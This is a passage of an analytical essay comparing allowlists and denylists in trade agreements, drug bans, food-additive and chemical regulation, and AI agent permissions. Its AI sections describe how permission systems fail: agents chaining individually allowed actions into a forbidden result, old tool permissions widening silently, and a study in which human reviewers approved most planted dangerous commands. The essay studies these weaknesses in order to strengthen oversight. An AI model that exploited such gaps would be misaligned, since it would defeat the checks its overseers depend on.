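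The second list also shows that, under default-allow, a new industry can start without permission and be restricted later. The list became shorter in 2025, but Huld's *2025 China Market Access Negative List* reports new restrictions on making drones and e-cigarettes and on selling medicines online. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* confirms that the changes included new approval requirements for civil drones. Companies in China had already been making drones and e-cigarettes for years when these changes were made.

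China has also opened some restricted services in a few places before deciding whether to open them everywhere. By June 2026 foreign companies could own hospitals outright in nine cities and provinces. Trials in biotechnology covered the province of Hainan and free-trade zones in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Officials can observe a newly permitted activity in these places while the restriction remains in force elsewhere.

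National investment figures are weak evidence of the list's effect. Foreign companies invested 327.3 billion yuan from January to May 2026, 8.6% less than a year earlier, while investment in high-tech industries rose by 19.4%. The list had 29 items in both years, so its length cannot explain either change. The absence of restrictions also does not ensure high investment. Manufacturing received 87 billion yuan and services received 234 billion, although many of the remaining restrictions are on services.

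A better estimate would compare industries that China removed from the list with similar industries that it left on, before and after the change. This comparison could still mislead if officials tend to open industries that foreign investors already want to enter. Studies of the Shanghai zone would also have to check whether companies made new investments or only registered in Shanghai what they would otherwise have registered in another Chinese city. In the second case, the zone would show a large gain without any increase in investment in China as a whole.

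### Do negative lists lead to deeper commitments?

Supporters of negative lists in trade argue that these lists make markets more open. Adlung and Mamdouh tested this on 40 regional trade agreements by comparing what each country promised its partners with what it had already promised at the WTO.

| Average share of commitments | 19 positive-list agreements | 21 negative-list agreements |
|---|---|---|
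| Market access better than at the WTO | 26.6% | 57.9% |
| National treatment better than at the WTO | 21.9% | 62.2% |
| National treatment worse than at the WTO | 3.5% | 4.7% |

The negative-list agreements improved on WTO commitments far more often, but Adlung and Mamdouh do not think the type of list necessarily caused the difference. Governments may choose a negative list because they already intend to open their markets. Many of the countries that had promised little at the WTO, and so had more room to improve, were also in the negative-list group. Stephenson (2015) adds that positive lists have been traditional in most agreements between developing countries, which may have had other reasons to commit less.

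Individual agreements vary widely. A positive-list agreement between Korea and Singapore improved 62% of market access commitments, a larger share than ten of the 21 negative-list agreements did. A negative-list agreement between Mexico and Nicaragua improved only 0.6%.

Japan used both types, so comparing its agreements holds one partner constant. Its two negative-list agreements improved an average of 57.5% of market access commitments, and its six positive-list agreements improved 29.4%. This is better evidence that the list matters, but the other partners still differed, with Chile and Mexico signing the negative-list agreements and Asian countries signing the positive-list ones.

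Countries can also make deep commitments with a positive list when they have enough reason to. Moldova joined the WTO in 2001 and listed 147 of about 155 kinds of service. The United States had listed 110, Japan 112 and the European Union 115. Moldova had to satisfy existing members, who generally expect more from countries that want to join.

Negative lists may open markets by accident. A trade ministry may agree to open every sector it does not reserve, without the officials responsible for some sectors realising that the agreement affects them. This is less likely under a positive list, because somebody has to choose each sector. Adlung and Mamdouh accept that a negative list might open more markets this way, but they do not consider accidents a good argument for using one.

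Deeper commitments also do not necessarily increase trade. Adlung and Mamdouh cite an estimate that countries' WTO commitments were about 2.3 times more restrictive than the policies they applied. A new commitment may therefore only make an existing policy harder to reverse.

### Old permissions and new AI tools

The effect of an AI permission can change, as the effect of the entry on recreational services did. Suppose that in 2024 a company allowed its assistant to "use the web browser", when the browser tool could only fetch a page and return the text. A newer tool with the same name can log in to websites, fill in forms and pay for things. Nobody has edited the list, but the assistant now has permission to make purchases. Broad allow rules for coding agents carry the same risk when a new model can do more with a permitted program.

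The company may also take longer than the United States did to notice that one of its entries covers something new. Antigua had to argue for two years that an old entry covered its services, whereas permission software matches the name of the tool and lets the action run. If a model interprets the company's written policy instead, a replacement model may interpret the same sentence differently.

The Chinese dispute suggests limiting how the assistant does something as well as what it does. "Fetch public web pages without logging in or submitting forms" would remain safe for longer than "use the web browser", if the software can enforce it. The company could also tie each permission to one version of a tool, so that a new version is unlisted until somebody reviews it. This requires more frequent reviews, because each entry serves for a shorter time. A broad prohibition can become more useful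 with age. For example, the EU AI Act's ban on intimate images may become more useful when it applies to future image generators.

### How often old entries cover new things

Two disputes cannot show how often this happens, because governments bring only the cases they think are worth pursuing. Adlung and Mamdouh's figures do not show it either, because they measure what countries promised, not what happened to services that appeared later.

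Researchers could use Japan's lists to test how much the default for unlisted services matters. They could choose 50 services that appeared after Japan signed its agreements, describe each to several trade lawyers, and ask whether Japan must let foreign companies supply it under each agreement. If the lawyers found that old entries on the positive lists covered 40 of the 50, the default would affect at most ten. The lawyers' disagreements would also show how much the answers depend on who reads the list.

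A similar test for AI would give an agent and its successor the same tasks and the same permission list. Researchers would record every permitted action that only the successor took, then ask the person who wrote the list which of those actions they would have refused. They would need to repeat the test with narrow and broad entries, since a list of exact commands might pass more easily than a list of named tools.

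## How each kind of list is evaded

Sellers who stand to gain from evading a denylist look for an item that it doesn't name yet. To evade an allowlist, they look for an exemption or an entry broad enough to cover what they want to sell. Drug and food regulators have decades of experience with both kinds of evasion.

### Replacing a banned drug

New psychoactive substances are mostly laboratory-made drugs that imitate cannabis, ecstasy, heroin and other controlled drugs. Where the law bans named compounds, substitution usually goes through four steps:

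1. A manufacturer changes a banned drug's molecule slightly, so that the new compound has a similar effect but is on no list.
2. Shops and websites sell it openly.
3. Laboratories find it in seized packets and in patients' blood, and officials collect evidence of harm.
4. The government bans it, and the manufacturer changes the molecule again.

New Zealand's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, described this problem in 2011. According to Scoop's *A Review of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1975*, officials could restrict a drug only after gathering enough evidence about its risks. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018) adds that listing a drug took up to two years after an expert committee recommended the listing.

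A simple calculation shows how much that delay is worth to a seller. Let L be the time officials take to ban a compound and s the time a seller needs to launch a replacement. If the seller starts work only when the ban takes effect, a legal version is on sale for this share of the time:

L / (L + s).

If officials take 24 months to ban a compound (L) and a seller then takes three months to replace it (s), a legal version is on sale 24/27 of the time, or 89%. If officials cut L to three months, the share falls to 50%. But a seller who starts work on the replacement as soon as the previous compound goes on sale can have it ready by the time of the ban, so a legal version is always available.

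New Zealand sped up its bans in 2011 by letting the government ban a compound temporarily while experts assessed it. The government used this power on 22 compounds in two years, but by 2013 between 200 and 300 compounds were still unregulated.

The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) runs an early warning system for these drugs. EUDA (2026) counts 50 that first appeared in Europe in 2025, about one a week, and monitors 1,050 in all. The *World Drug Report 2026* (2026), from the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), counts 755 on the market worldwide in 2024, including 118 identified for the first time. By August 2026, UNODC (2026) had received reports of more than 1,500.

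These counts depend on what laboratories look for and when they report it. UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025) earlier put the 2024 figures at 688 and 101. It also shows that the number of new drugs rises and falls, and that it was at its lowest in a decade in 2022. None of the counts separates drugs that manufacturers designed to get round a ban from those they would have made anyway.

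After governments agreed to control HHC, a chemically modified cannabis compound, other compounds of the same kind became widely available, according to EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026). The same thing happens with the chemicals that illegal laboratories use as ingredients. When governments control one, producers switch to a closely related one. The substitute usually has no known legitimate use, so producers make it only because it isn't on the list.

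A replacement can be more dangerous than the drug it replaces, because users and doctors know less about it. In 2025, European sellers passed off one stimulant as another, and some buyers were poisoned. The probability of harm in the earlier cost rule is higher for a close relative of a banned drug than for an unlisted substance picked at random.

### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S

Substitution can happen without bad intentions. Manufacturers used bisphenol A (BPA) for decades in hard clear plastic, food can linings and heat-sensitive receipt paper. Researchers became concerned that it imitates the hormone oestrogen. The European Union banned it from baby bottles in 2011 and almost entirely from receipt paper in 2020.

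Many paper manufacturers switched from bisphenol A (BPA) to bisphenol S (BPS), which no restriction named. Both molecules have two identical rings, joined by a carbon atom in BPA and by a sulphur atom in BPS. This similarity makes BPS a convenient replacement, but also gives it a good chance of acting on the same hormone receptors. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 laboratory and animal studies of BPS and a third bisphenol, and concluded that both were about as hormonally active as BPA. In 2023 the European Union identified BPS as a substance of very high concern because of its effects on hormones and reproduction.

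A customer who bought a "BPA-free" product in those years could not tell whether the replacement was safer. The label was accurate, and the manufacturer may have believed it had removed a hazard. Chemists call it regrettable substitution when the replacement for a hazardous substance turns out to be harmful too. A manufacturer that must replace a banned substance quickly, and needs no approval for the replacement, has little reason to spend years testing it.

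### Banning relatives and whole classes

One of the two main ways lawmakers make a denylist harder to evade is an analogue ban, which covers anything sufficiently similar to a listed item. Under a 1986 American law, courts can treat a drug as banned if its structure is substantially similar to that of a strictly controlled drug and it has, or its seller claims it has, a substantially similar effect. The law applies only to substances meant for human consumption, so sellers began printing "not for human consumption" on packets.

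An analogue ban can cover a new drug without a new entry on the list. It does this by adding a legal standard to a list of rules. But somebody has to judge whether each drug is substantially similar to a listed one, and chemists called as witnesses can disagree. A seller may not know whether a product is legal until a jury decides.

The second is a class ban, in which lawmakers describe a basic molecular structure and the changes chemists can make to it, and ban every compound that fits. A chemist can check a new compound against the text. In April 2010 Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone together with most of its chemical relatives. Sellers soon offered naphyrone, a related compound just outside the definition, and the government had to ban that in July.

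Class bans can also cover too much. In December 2016 Britain banned a broad class of synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis. The ban had to exempt several compounds with legitimate medical uses, so the denylist contained a small allowlist.

Even a class ban that works may only shift the market to another family of drugs. Nitazenes are very strong synthetic opioids, drugs that act like heroin. China, where manufacturers made many of them, first controlled ten by name. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* warned that the market might turn to other nitazenes or to another family. China banned all nitazenes in July 2025, and reports of another family, the orphines, have since increased in Europe.

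EUDA thinks the increase is probably linked to the ban. The ban cannot be the only cause, because some orphines had reached Europe in 2024. Nine new ones have appeared since. Europe recorded 18 deaths linked to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026.

A class ban still takes longer to evade than a ban on one compound. Manufacturers have fewer families of compounds to choose from than variations on one structure, and a new family takes more work. A European Union regulation of December 2024 takes a similar approach. It bans BPA from most materials that touch food, and also covers other bisphenols that the EU has officially classified as hazardous in certain ways. An untested bisphenol can still escape the regulation, because officials have no evidence on which to classify it.

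### Britain changes the default

Britain had banned more than 500 of these drugs under its denylist, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, by the time it changed its approach, according to Home Office (2018). In May 2016 the Psychoactive Substances Act made it a crime to produce, import or supply any substance that affects the mind, unless it is exempt. The exemptions cover medicines, alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act. The new law was default-deny for suppliers, who faced up to seven years in prison, but possession remained legal outside prisons.

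The open trade in these drugs ended quickly. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reports that within six months 31 "head shops", which sold them over the counter, had shut and another 332 retailers had been identified as no longer selling them. Some shops closed before the Act took effect. One officer said 14 of the 24 shops in his area had shut before the police could deliver a warning letter. Most British websites selling the drugs also closed or removed them, though sales continued on the dark web.

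Use by adults fell considerably, mainly among people aged 16 to 24, but did not change significantly among children. There was no sign of a fall in the use of nitrous oxide (laughing gas). Street dealers became the main source, especially of synthetic cannabinoids.

| Measure | Around the year before the Act | Around the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone enquiries to the UK poisons service about these drugs | 464 | 143 |
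| Adults starting treatment for them in England | 2,042 | 1,450 |
| Adults in treatment for them in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| Deaths involving them in England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving them in Scotland | 125 | 304 |

The Act does not account for all of the improvement. Enquiries to the poisons service had already fallen from 669 to 464 in the year before the Act took effect, possibly because the police and trading standards officers had started closing shops. Hospital studies in Edinburgh and London found no statistically significant fall in the number of patients who had taken these drugs.

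The figures for deaths are harder to interpret. The fall in England and Wales is small enough to be chance. When Scotland is included, the total doubles from 167 before the Act to 334 after it. But Scotland counts any death to which one of these drugs may have contributed, while England and Wales count only deaths where the certificate names one. Most of the Scottish deaths also involved other drugs, such as heroin or methadone.

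Etizolam, a sedative, was implicated in 259 of the Scottish deaths, up from 100 the year before. In December 2016 the government's advisers had recommended a temporary ban on it under the 1971 law. The minister refused because a temporary ban would have ended the offence of possessing etizolam in prison. The government did not move the drug to the 1971 law until June 2017.

The government had also wanted to end the "game of cat and mouse" with manufacturers, but the Home Office concluded that this had not happened. New compounds continued to appear, although the evidence came from a small number of samples. One possible reason is that the old denylist remained in force. Drugs on it carry heavier penalties and are illegal to possess, so manufacturers still gain by inventing drugs that are not listed. Manufacturers also sell to countries that kept their denylists.

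The new law's exemptions also left gaps. Several people charged with supplying nitrous oxide argued that it was exempt as a medicine, since hospitals use it for pain. This was reasonable to try, because the exemption covered a type of product and the same gas can be a medicine or a party drug. The Court of Appeal considered what the canisters were for, and rejected the argument for those that had not been made for medical use and that the sellers meant for recreation.

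Critics read the same evidence less favourably. Transform, a charity that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, argues in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) that the trade had simply moved to street dealers. Academics writing in The Conversation say they had predicted that use would shift towards prisoners and homeless people. The Home Office accepted that use in prisons had continued or grown. It also accepted that it could not tell whether total harm from drugs had fallen, because nobody knew how many people had switched to other drugs.

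### New Zealand's empty list

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2013 also changed the default, but it let a company sell a recreational drug if the company showed that the product posed no more than a low risk of harm. Advice from the New Zealand Ministry of Health (2014) compared this with the rules for new medicines and novel foods, where industry also has to provide the evidence. If the scheme worked, manufacturers would have a reason to make safer drugs instead of merely unlisted ones.

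New Zealand has approved no products under the full scheme. Some products received interim approval in July 2013 and stayed on sale while officials wrote the detailed rules. Residents complained about the drugs, and animal welfare campaigners marched against testing them on animals. In May 2014 Parliament cancelled all the interim approvals and barred the use of animal tests to support new approvals. According to Scoop's *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act passed*, the government thought animal testing was justified for medicines but not for recreational drugs.

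The expert committee may still use animal tests as grounds for refusing a product. No accepted alternative can yet show that a product is low-risk, so a company has no way to meet the standard. An official quoted by the New Zealand Drug Foundation said at the time that approval without animal testing was not possible. Far North District Council's *Review Research Report Psychoactive Substances Local Approved Products Policy* (2026) confirms that there were still no approved products in April 2026. Every five years, the council must by law review its rules on where shops can sell such products. It could not assess the rules in this review because no such shop had ever opened. Fifty-two councils have similar rules.

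Cost might have discouraged applicants anyway. The New Zealand Ministry of Health charges NZ$175,000 for an application and NZ$88,000 a year for an approved product, and expects the first approval to take at least two years. Five years on the market would cost NZ$615,000 in fees, plus the cost of the trials.

Buyers still wanted the drugs, and the ministry concluded in 2018 that the Act had driven the market underground, where officials could do little to monitor it. Convictions under the Act rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and coroners were investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to these drugs. Researchers had seen fewer medical emergencies involving synthetic cannabinoids soon after the interim products came off sale, so the ban may have helped at first. The Borrin Foundation's *Safer drug laws for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) calls the Act promising but says it was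 soon "hamstrung to the point of uselessness".

New Zealand tested a default-deny rule with no usable way onto the list, so its experience is a poor test of approval itself. People who cannot get an item approved may give it up or get it somewhere the list does not apply.

### Ingredients that skip approval

The loophole in American food law is the 1958 exemption for ingredients generally recognised as safe (GRAS). Congress wrote it for familiar ingredients such as salt and vinegar, but did not require the FDA to decide which ingredients qualify.

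A company can therefore decide for itself. It gathers published evidence, usually asks experts whether they consider the intended use safe, and starts selling. It may notify the FDA but does not have to. According to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026), companies have had this freedom for nearly 70 years.

The experts who decide whether a substance is safe are seldom independent of its manufacturer. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012, a sample that includes only companies willing to show the agency their reasoning. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety decision in about 22% of the notices, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made it in 13%. A panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made the decision in the other 64% or so.

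When the FDA receives a notice, it can reply that it has no questions or that the notice gives an insufficient basis for calling the ingredient safe. A company that expects the latter can ask the agency to stop evaluating. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), 231 of the 1,215 notices resolved so far (19%) ended at the company's request. Under the current rules, stopping has no regulatory consequences for the company.

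Nobody knows how many ingredients have entered the food supply without a notice to the FDA. In 2011 Neltner and colleagues estimated about 1,000. The FDA now expects that if it required companies already selling such ingredients to report them, it would receive 2,418 submissions about human food. The number of ingredients could differ, because two companies may report the same one and some may report nothing.

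### The FDA's proposal of August 2026

On 11 August 2026 the FDA proposed to make notices compulsory. Seven exceptions would cover ingredients it has already dealt with in another way, and some traditional foods. The proposal would let the agency see more of what companies use, but would not give it a veto.

| | Food additive | GRAS ingredient now | GRAS ingredient under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
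| Must the company tell the FDA? | Yes | No | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Must the FDA agree before sale? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides first whether it is safe? | The FDA | The company | The company |

A company could sell an ingredient before sending the FDA a notice and while the FDA evaluated it. The company would meet the requirement once the FDA accepted the notice for review. The review could then take up to 360 days. If it stopped early, the company would no longer meet the requirement, so it would have much less reason to withdraw a weak notice.

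For an ingredient already on sale, a company could instead send a short form with the ingredient's name, its uses and proof that it was on the market. The form would not need to include safety evidence. The FDA would publish these forms and could ask for a full notice later. This resembles the grandfathering of older chemicals, except that being on the public list would not imply that an ingredient may stay in use.

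The FDA argues that it often learns about an unsafe ingredient only after people fall ill. Its examples, listed by the law firm Covington (2026), include drinks that mix caffeine with alcohol, delta-8 THC (an intoxicating hemp compound), and tara flour (a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree).

Harrison and Smith (2026), in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, dispute what these examples prove. Both are lawyers at Venable, a firm that advises food companies. They point out that the FDA had already concluded delta-8 THC was an unsafe additive, but only sent warning letters. Tara flour was linked to about 400 reports of illness. The FDA found no sign that the company had ever decided the flour was GRAS, so a duty to report that decision might not have produced a notice.

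Harrison and Smith mainly object to mandatory notices because careful companies would comply while those with the weakest evidence kept quiet. Failing to notify would not in itself make a food illegal. It would only make the FDA more likely to examine the ingredient, if the agency discovered it. They also doubt that the FDA could keep up after losing many staff, and they question its legal authority to require notices. In 2016 the FDA agreed that it had no express power to require them, though it said that a requirement might still be lawful.

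The argument about careless companies is strong but incomplete, because companies that buy ingredients can also use a public list. Suppose that 90 of 100 ingredients are well tested and all 90 are on the list, along with two of the ten poorly tested ones. All eight unlisted ingredients would then be poorly tested, compared with 10% of ingredients overall. A food manufacturer could refuse to buy unlisted ingredients without waiting for the FDA to find them. This would not help when the same company makes the ingredient and sells the finished food.

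People who want premarket approval have the opposite complaint, because a company would still choose its own experts and could sell an ingredient for more than a year before the FDA finished its review. The agency replies that it has no authority to require approval, because Congress exempted these ingredients. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has asked Congress for stronger powers. Members have introduced several bills, but in August none had support from both parties.

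The proposal has no legal force yet. Sherman (2026), in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, reports that FDA officials were still defending it at a webinar in October, and the public can comment until 9 December 2026. Even if the FDA issued the final rule that day, companies would not have to comply until August 2028.

### Which leak is easier to see and close

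The gaps in a denylist are everything it leaves out, so nobody can find them by reading the list, and closing one leaves the others open. European laboratories find new drugs by continually testing seized packets and patients' blood, usually after people have started taking them. Bisphenol S (BPS) took longer to catch than most drugs because its effects on hormones were much harder to notice than an overdose.

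The gaps in an allowlist are written into the law, so they are easy to find. Congress could close the GRAS exemption in the 1958 law with one amendment, but it has stayed open because companies rely on it and because approving every ingredient would take a great deal of work. Ingredients used under the exemption are harder to detect than new drugs, since no laboratory looks for them and no company has to report them. Requiring companies to report these ingredients would address that problem, even if the ingredients still didn't need approval.

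An AI agent can combine individually allowed actions to produce a result that its allowlist was meant to prevent. Broad entries, such as users' rules that allow any Python command, are easy to spot when reading the list, but these combinations are harder to find because no single entry is at fault.

Software also has an advantage over food law because it can record every action and the allowlist entry that allowed it. Suppose an agent performs 50,000 actions in a month, and five broad entries allowed 2,000 of them. An administrator can check those 2,000 records to see what the entries let through, then replace the entries with narrower ones. With a denylist, the administrator would have to search all 50,000 records without knowing what to look for.

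Gaps in an allowlist are therefore usually easier to close than gaps in a denylist, and in software they are also easier to see. Closing them takes more than deleting the broad entries, because users also need a quick way to get legitimate commands approved. Without one, they may move their work to a tool that the company does not control, as New Zealand's drug buyers moved to dealers.

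## Can the approver keep up?

How soon a user gets an answer depends mostly on how much spare time the reviewers have. In the simplest model of a queue, applications arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and some reviews happen to take longer than others. The average time from application to decision, in years, is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

where both terms are numbers of applications a year. For a reviewer who can complete 500 a year, this gives:

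| Applications a year | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 450 | About 7 days |
| 495 | About 73 days |
| 550 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 50 a year |

An increase of 10%, from 450 to 495, makes the average time ten times as long. A reviewer who is free for a tenth of the year soon catches up after a busy month, while one who is free for a hundredth of it may take most of the year. An agency with just enough staff for its average workload will therefore have long queues.

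A reviewer who receives 550 applications but has time for only 500 full reviews can fail by reviewing each one fully and letting the queue grow, or by spending about 9% less time on each to finish them all. With 5,000 applications, the second approach would leave a tenth of the proper time for each, and the reviewer would approve most of them without a real check, which is usually called rubber-stamping. Applicants notice delays and complain, but rubber-stamping is harder to detect because the decisions arrive on time.

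### New chemicals in America since 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), an American company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company could start after 90 days unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted. According to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal finding on only about 20% of notices and dropped the rest, so those companies could go ahead.

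Congress changed the default in June 2016. A company must now wait until the EPA has made a finding, however long that takes. The agency estimates that this multiplied its workload by five, but its funding for the programme stayed roughly level for six years. GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA typically finished less than 10% of its reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022. The EPA can extend a review by up to 90 more days for good cause, but by the time of the report it had done so only once, after a government shutdown.

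The EPA's yearly totals show how the backlog developed. The last two columns below are calculated from those totals. Withdrawn notices count as completed but not as decisions. Each fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Notices completed | Open at year end | Share of decisions with no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 423 | 22% |
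| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 574 | 22% |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 374 | 77% |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 249 | 66% |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 302 | 58% |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 384 | 29% |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 439 | 19% |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 415 | 22% |

The later backlog grew because the EPA completed fewer notices from 2021 to 2023 than it received, even though companies sent in about half as many after 2018 as before. In 2024 it completed slightly more than it received, which barely reduced the number already open. At that year's pace, it would have needed almost two years to clear the open notices even if no new ones had arrived.

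The backlog has changed little since. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, counted 453 notices under review on 28 May 2026 (*The TSCA Backlog*, 2026). Of these, 416 were more than 90 days old and 307 more than a year old. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) gives a total of 571 submissions on 1 June, down from 584 in January. That total probably includes exemption applications, such as those for chemicals made in small amounts.

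In fiscal 2025, the EPA decided 18 of the notices it had received that year. These decisions took less than six months on average, while reviews in general took years. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell sees this as a hopeful sign, but no notice received and decided within the same fiscal year could have taken more than 12 months. The average leaves out the slow cases from 2025, which were still open.

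Delay can harm the public as well as the applicants. *New Chemicals Program* (GAO, 2025) reports that 16 of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed had experienced delays, and that some said the delays gave existing chemicals, most of which had been grandfathered, an advantage over new ones. If a new solvent is safer than the one it would replace, workers keep breathing the old one while the EPA decides. But some new chemicals are no safer than the old ones, as bisphenol S showed. The 19 companies are too few to represent the industry, and GAO did not check everything they said about their losses.

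### Who is holding up the reviews

The American Chemistry Council blames the system's structure, funding and lack of accountability, and says Congress never designed the system for its current workload. In its *New Chemicals Analysis*, the council also complains that the EPA often imposes overly strict conditions without a clear scientific reason.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, blames the companies. EDF's *Myths and Facts on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* counts 278 reviews that had been held up for more than a year by April 2025, and classes every one of them as waiting for industry:

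- In 78 cases the company was disputing the EPA's assessment of the risk.
- In 75 the two sides were negotiating the terms of an order, which sets the conditions for making the chemical.
- In 75 the EPA was waiting for the company to sign an order.
- In 50 it was waiting for the company to do something else.

The last two groups, 125 cases, were clearly waiting for the company. The other 153 were disagreements, which EPA staff also had to work on. The EPA's own count for the same month was much less favourable to EDF's argument. Of all 427 open notices, it listed 136 as waiting for the companies and 291 as waiting for the EPA. The EPA must therefore have counted roughly half or more of EDF's 278 cases as waiting for its own staff.

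EDF's argument about repeated work is better supported. Companies often send new information after the EPA's first assessment, which the agency then has to revise. Of the 258 risk assessments the EPA completed between October 2024 and March 2025, 80 were revisions. EDF says companies should have included much of the new information in their original notices. Manufacturers told GAO that the EPA should make its requirements clearer, which suggests that some of them did not know what to send.

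Neither count can settle the argument, because a company that refuses to sign an order may be resisting a reasonable safeguard or an unreasonable one. Independent toxicologists could examine 50 disputed cases, without knowing which side took which position, and judge whether the evidence supported the EPA's conditions. If it did in 45 of them, the companies would be mostly responsible for the delays.

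### Pressure to find fewer hazards

The backlog fell fastest in fiscal 2019 and 2020, from 574 notices to 249. In those two years the EPA also allowed far more chemicals without restrictions than before or after. *Report of Investigation* (2024), by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes what was happening inside the agency.

Managers testified that everyone knew 90 days was too short. Political appointees held weekly meetings about late cases, and one witness described the pressure as "pushing us like animals in a farm". The pressure was greatest on the scientists who assessed risks to human health, because their part took longest and left the most room for disagreement. They often had little or no test data on a new chemical and had to judge it by a similar one, without written guidance on how to choose the similar chemical.

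Witnesses said that cases moved faster when an assessor found fewer hazards, because companies contested unfavourable findings. An average case went through two or three rounds of objections and replies. Assessors who did not argue with their managers' edits also finished sooner. When assessors did argue, managers described a few of them as too conservative. The inspector general concluded that one of these assessors had received a lower performance rating and missed out on an award in retaliation for disagreeing.

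The incentives at the EPA all favoured approval. An assessor who found a hazard could expect objections from the company, more work and an unhappy manager, while one who missed a hazard would probably never hear about it. None of this proves that the EPA approved unsafe chemicals. The managers may have been right that some assessors were too cautious, and the agency's policy on unrestricted approvals changed with its political leadership.

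### Fees for faster drug reviews

Congress tried to solve a similar problem for medicines in 1992, when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies that applied for approval. In return, the FDA agreed to a goal for 1997 of deciding 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. A drug is not automatically approved if the FDA misses its target date, and the FDA can meet the target by refusing the drug.

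The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, GAO reported in 2002. Most of the improvement seems to have come from hiring. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues found in 2003 that adding staff shortened reviews, whether fees or taxes paid for the staff.

The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that the share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was nearly the same for 1985–92 (3.1%) and 1993–2000 (3.5%). Within the second period, however, the share rose from 1.6% for drugs approved in the first four years to 5.3% for those approved in the last four. A few withdrawals can change these percentages a lot, since the FDA approves only a few dozen new drugs a year.

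Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of the deadlines themselves. They reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals and severe warnings, than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff challenged the data, and the researchers published corrected figures. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a further study in 2012. Difficult drugs may take the longest to review and also cause the most trouble afterwards, which could explain part of the pattern. The rest would be mild rubber-stamping, in which reviewers who are short of time stop asking questions.

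In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had been worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the harm from drugs later withdrawn came to 56,000 at most. On these figures, the fees were clearly worthwhile. But the researchers obtained the first range by converting economic gains into years of life, not by counting patients who lived longer, and the second figure covers only one kind of harm from hasty reviews.

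### The person approving an agent's actions

A programmer who supervises AI agents can become overloaded within an hour. If reading a permission prompt properly takes 30 seconds, an agent that sends 40 prompts an hour uses 20 minutes of the programmer's time, and three such agents use the full hour. The agents stop working until they get an answer, so the programmer has a strong reason to read less carefully.

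Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone does not show that they are careless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they can say no. They may look harder at plans because they see fewer of them, or they may find more to dislike, since a harmless plan can still be the wrong way to do the job.

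To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the approval prompt for one ordinary command showed the text of a clearly dangerous one instead. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

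The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases in which they disagreed make it possible to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a person had also checked every command that the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. This would have taken a great deal of reading for a very small gain, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. That is about 5%, which is worse than their overall rate, so people may be least useful on the commands that the classifier misses.

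The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start.

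The artificial setting could have affected the results in either direction. Testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage, which would make them look more careless than ordinary programmers. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which would have the opposite effect. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers refused. The classifier is unlikely to have reached 89% by refusing too much, since it rarely blocked harmless commands in earlier tests.

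Even if the true figure for people at work were three times as high, they would still miss most dangerous commands. Some people avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypassPermissions. Too many prompts can encourage this avoidance. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks.

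### Four remedies under a growing workload

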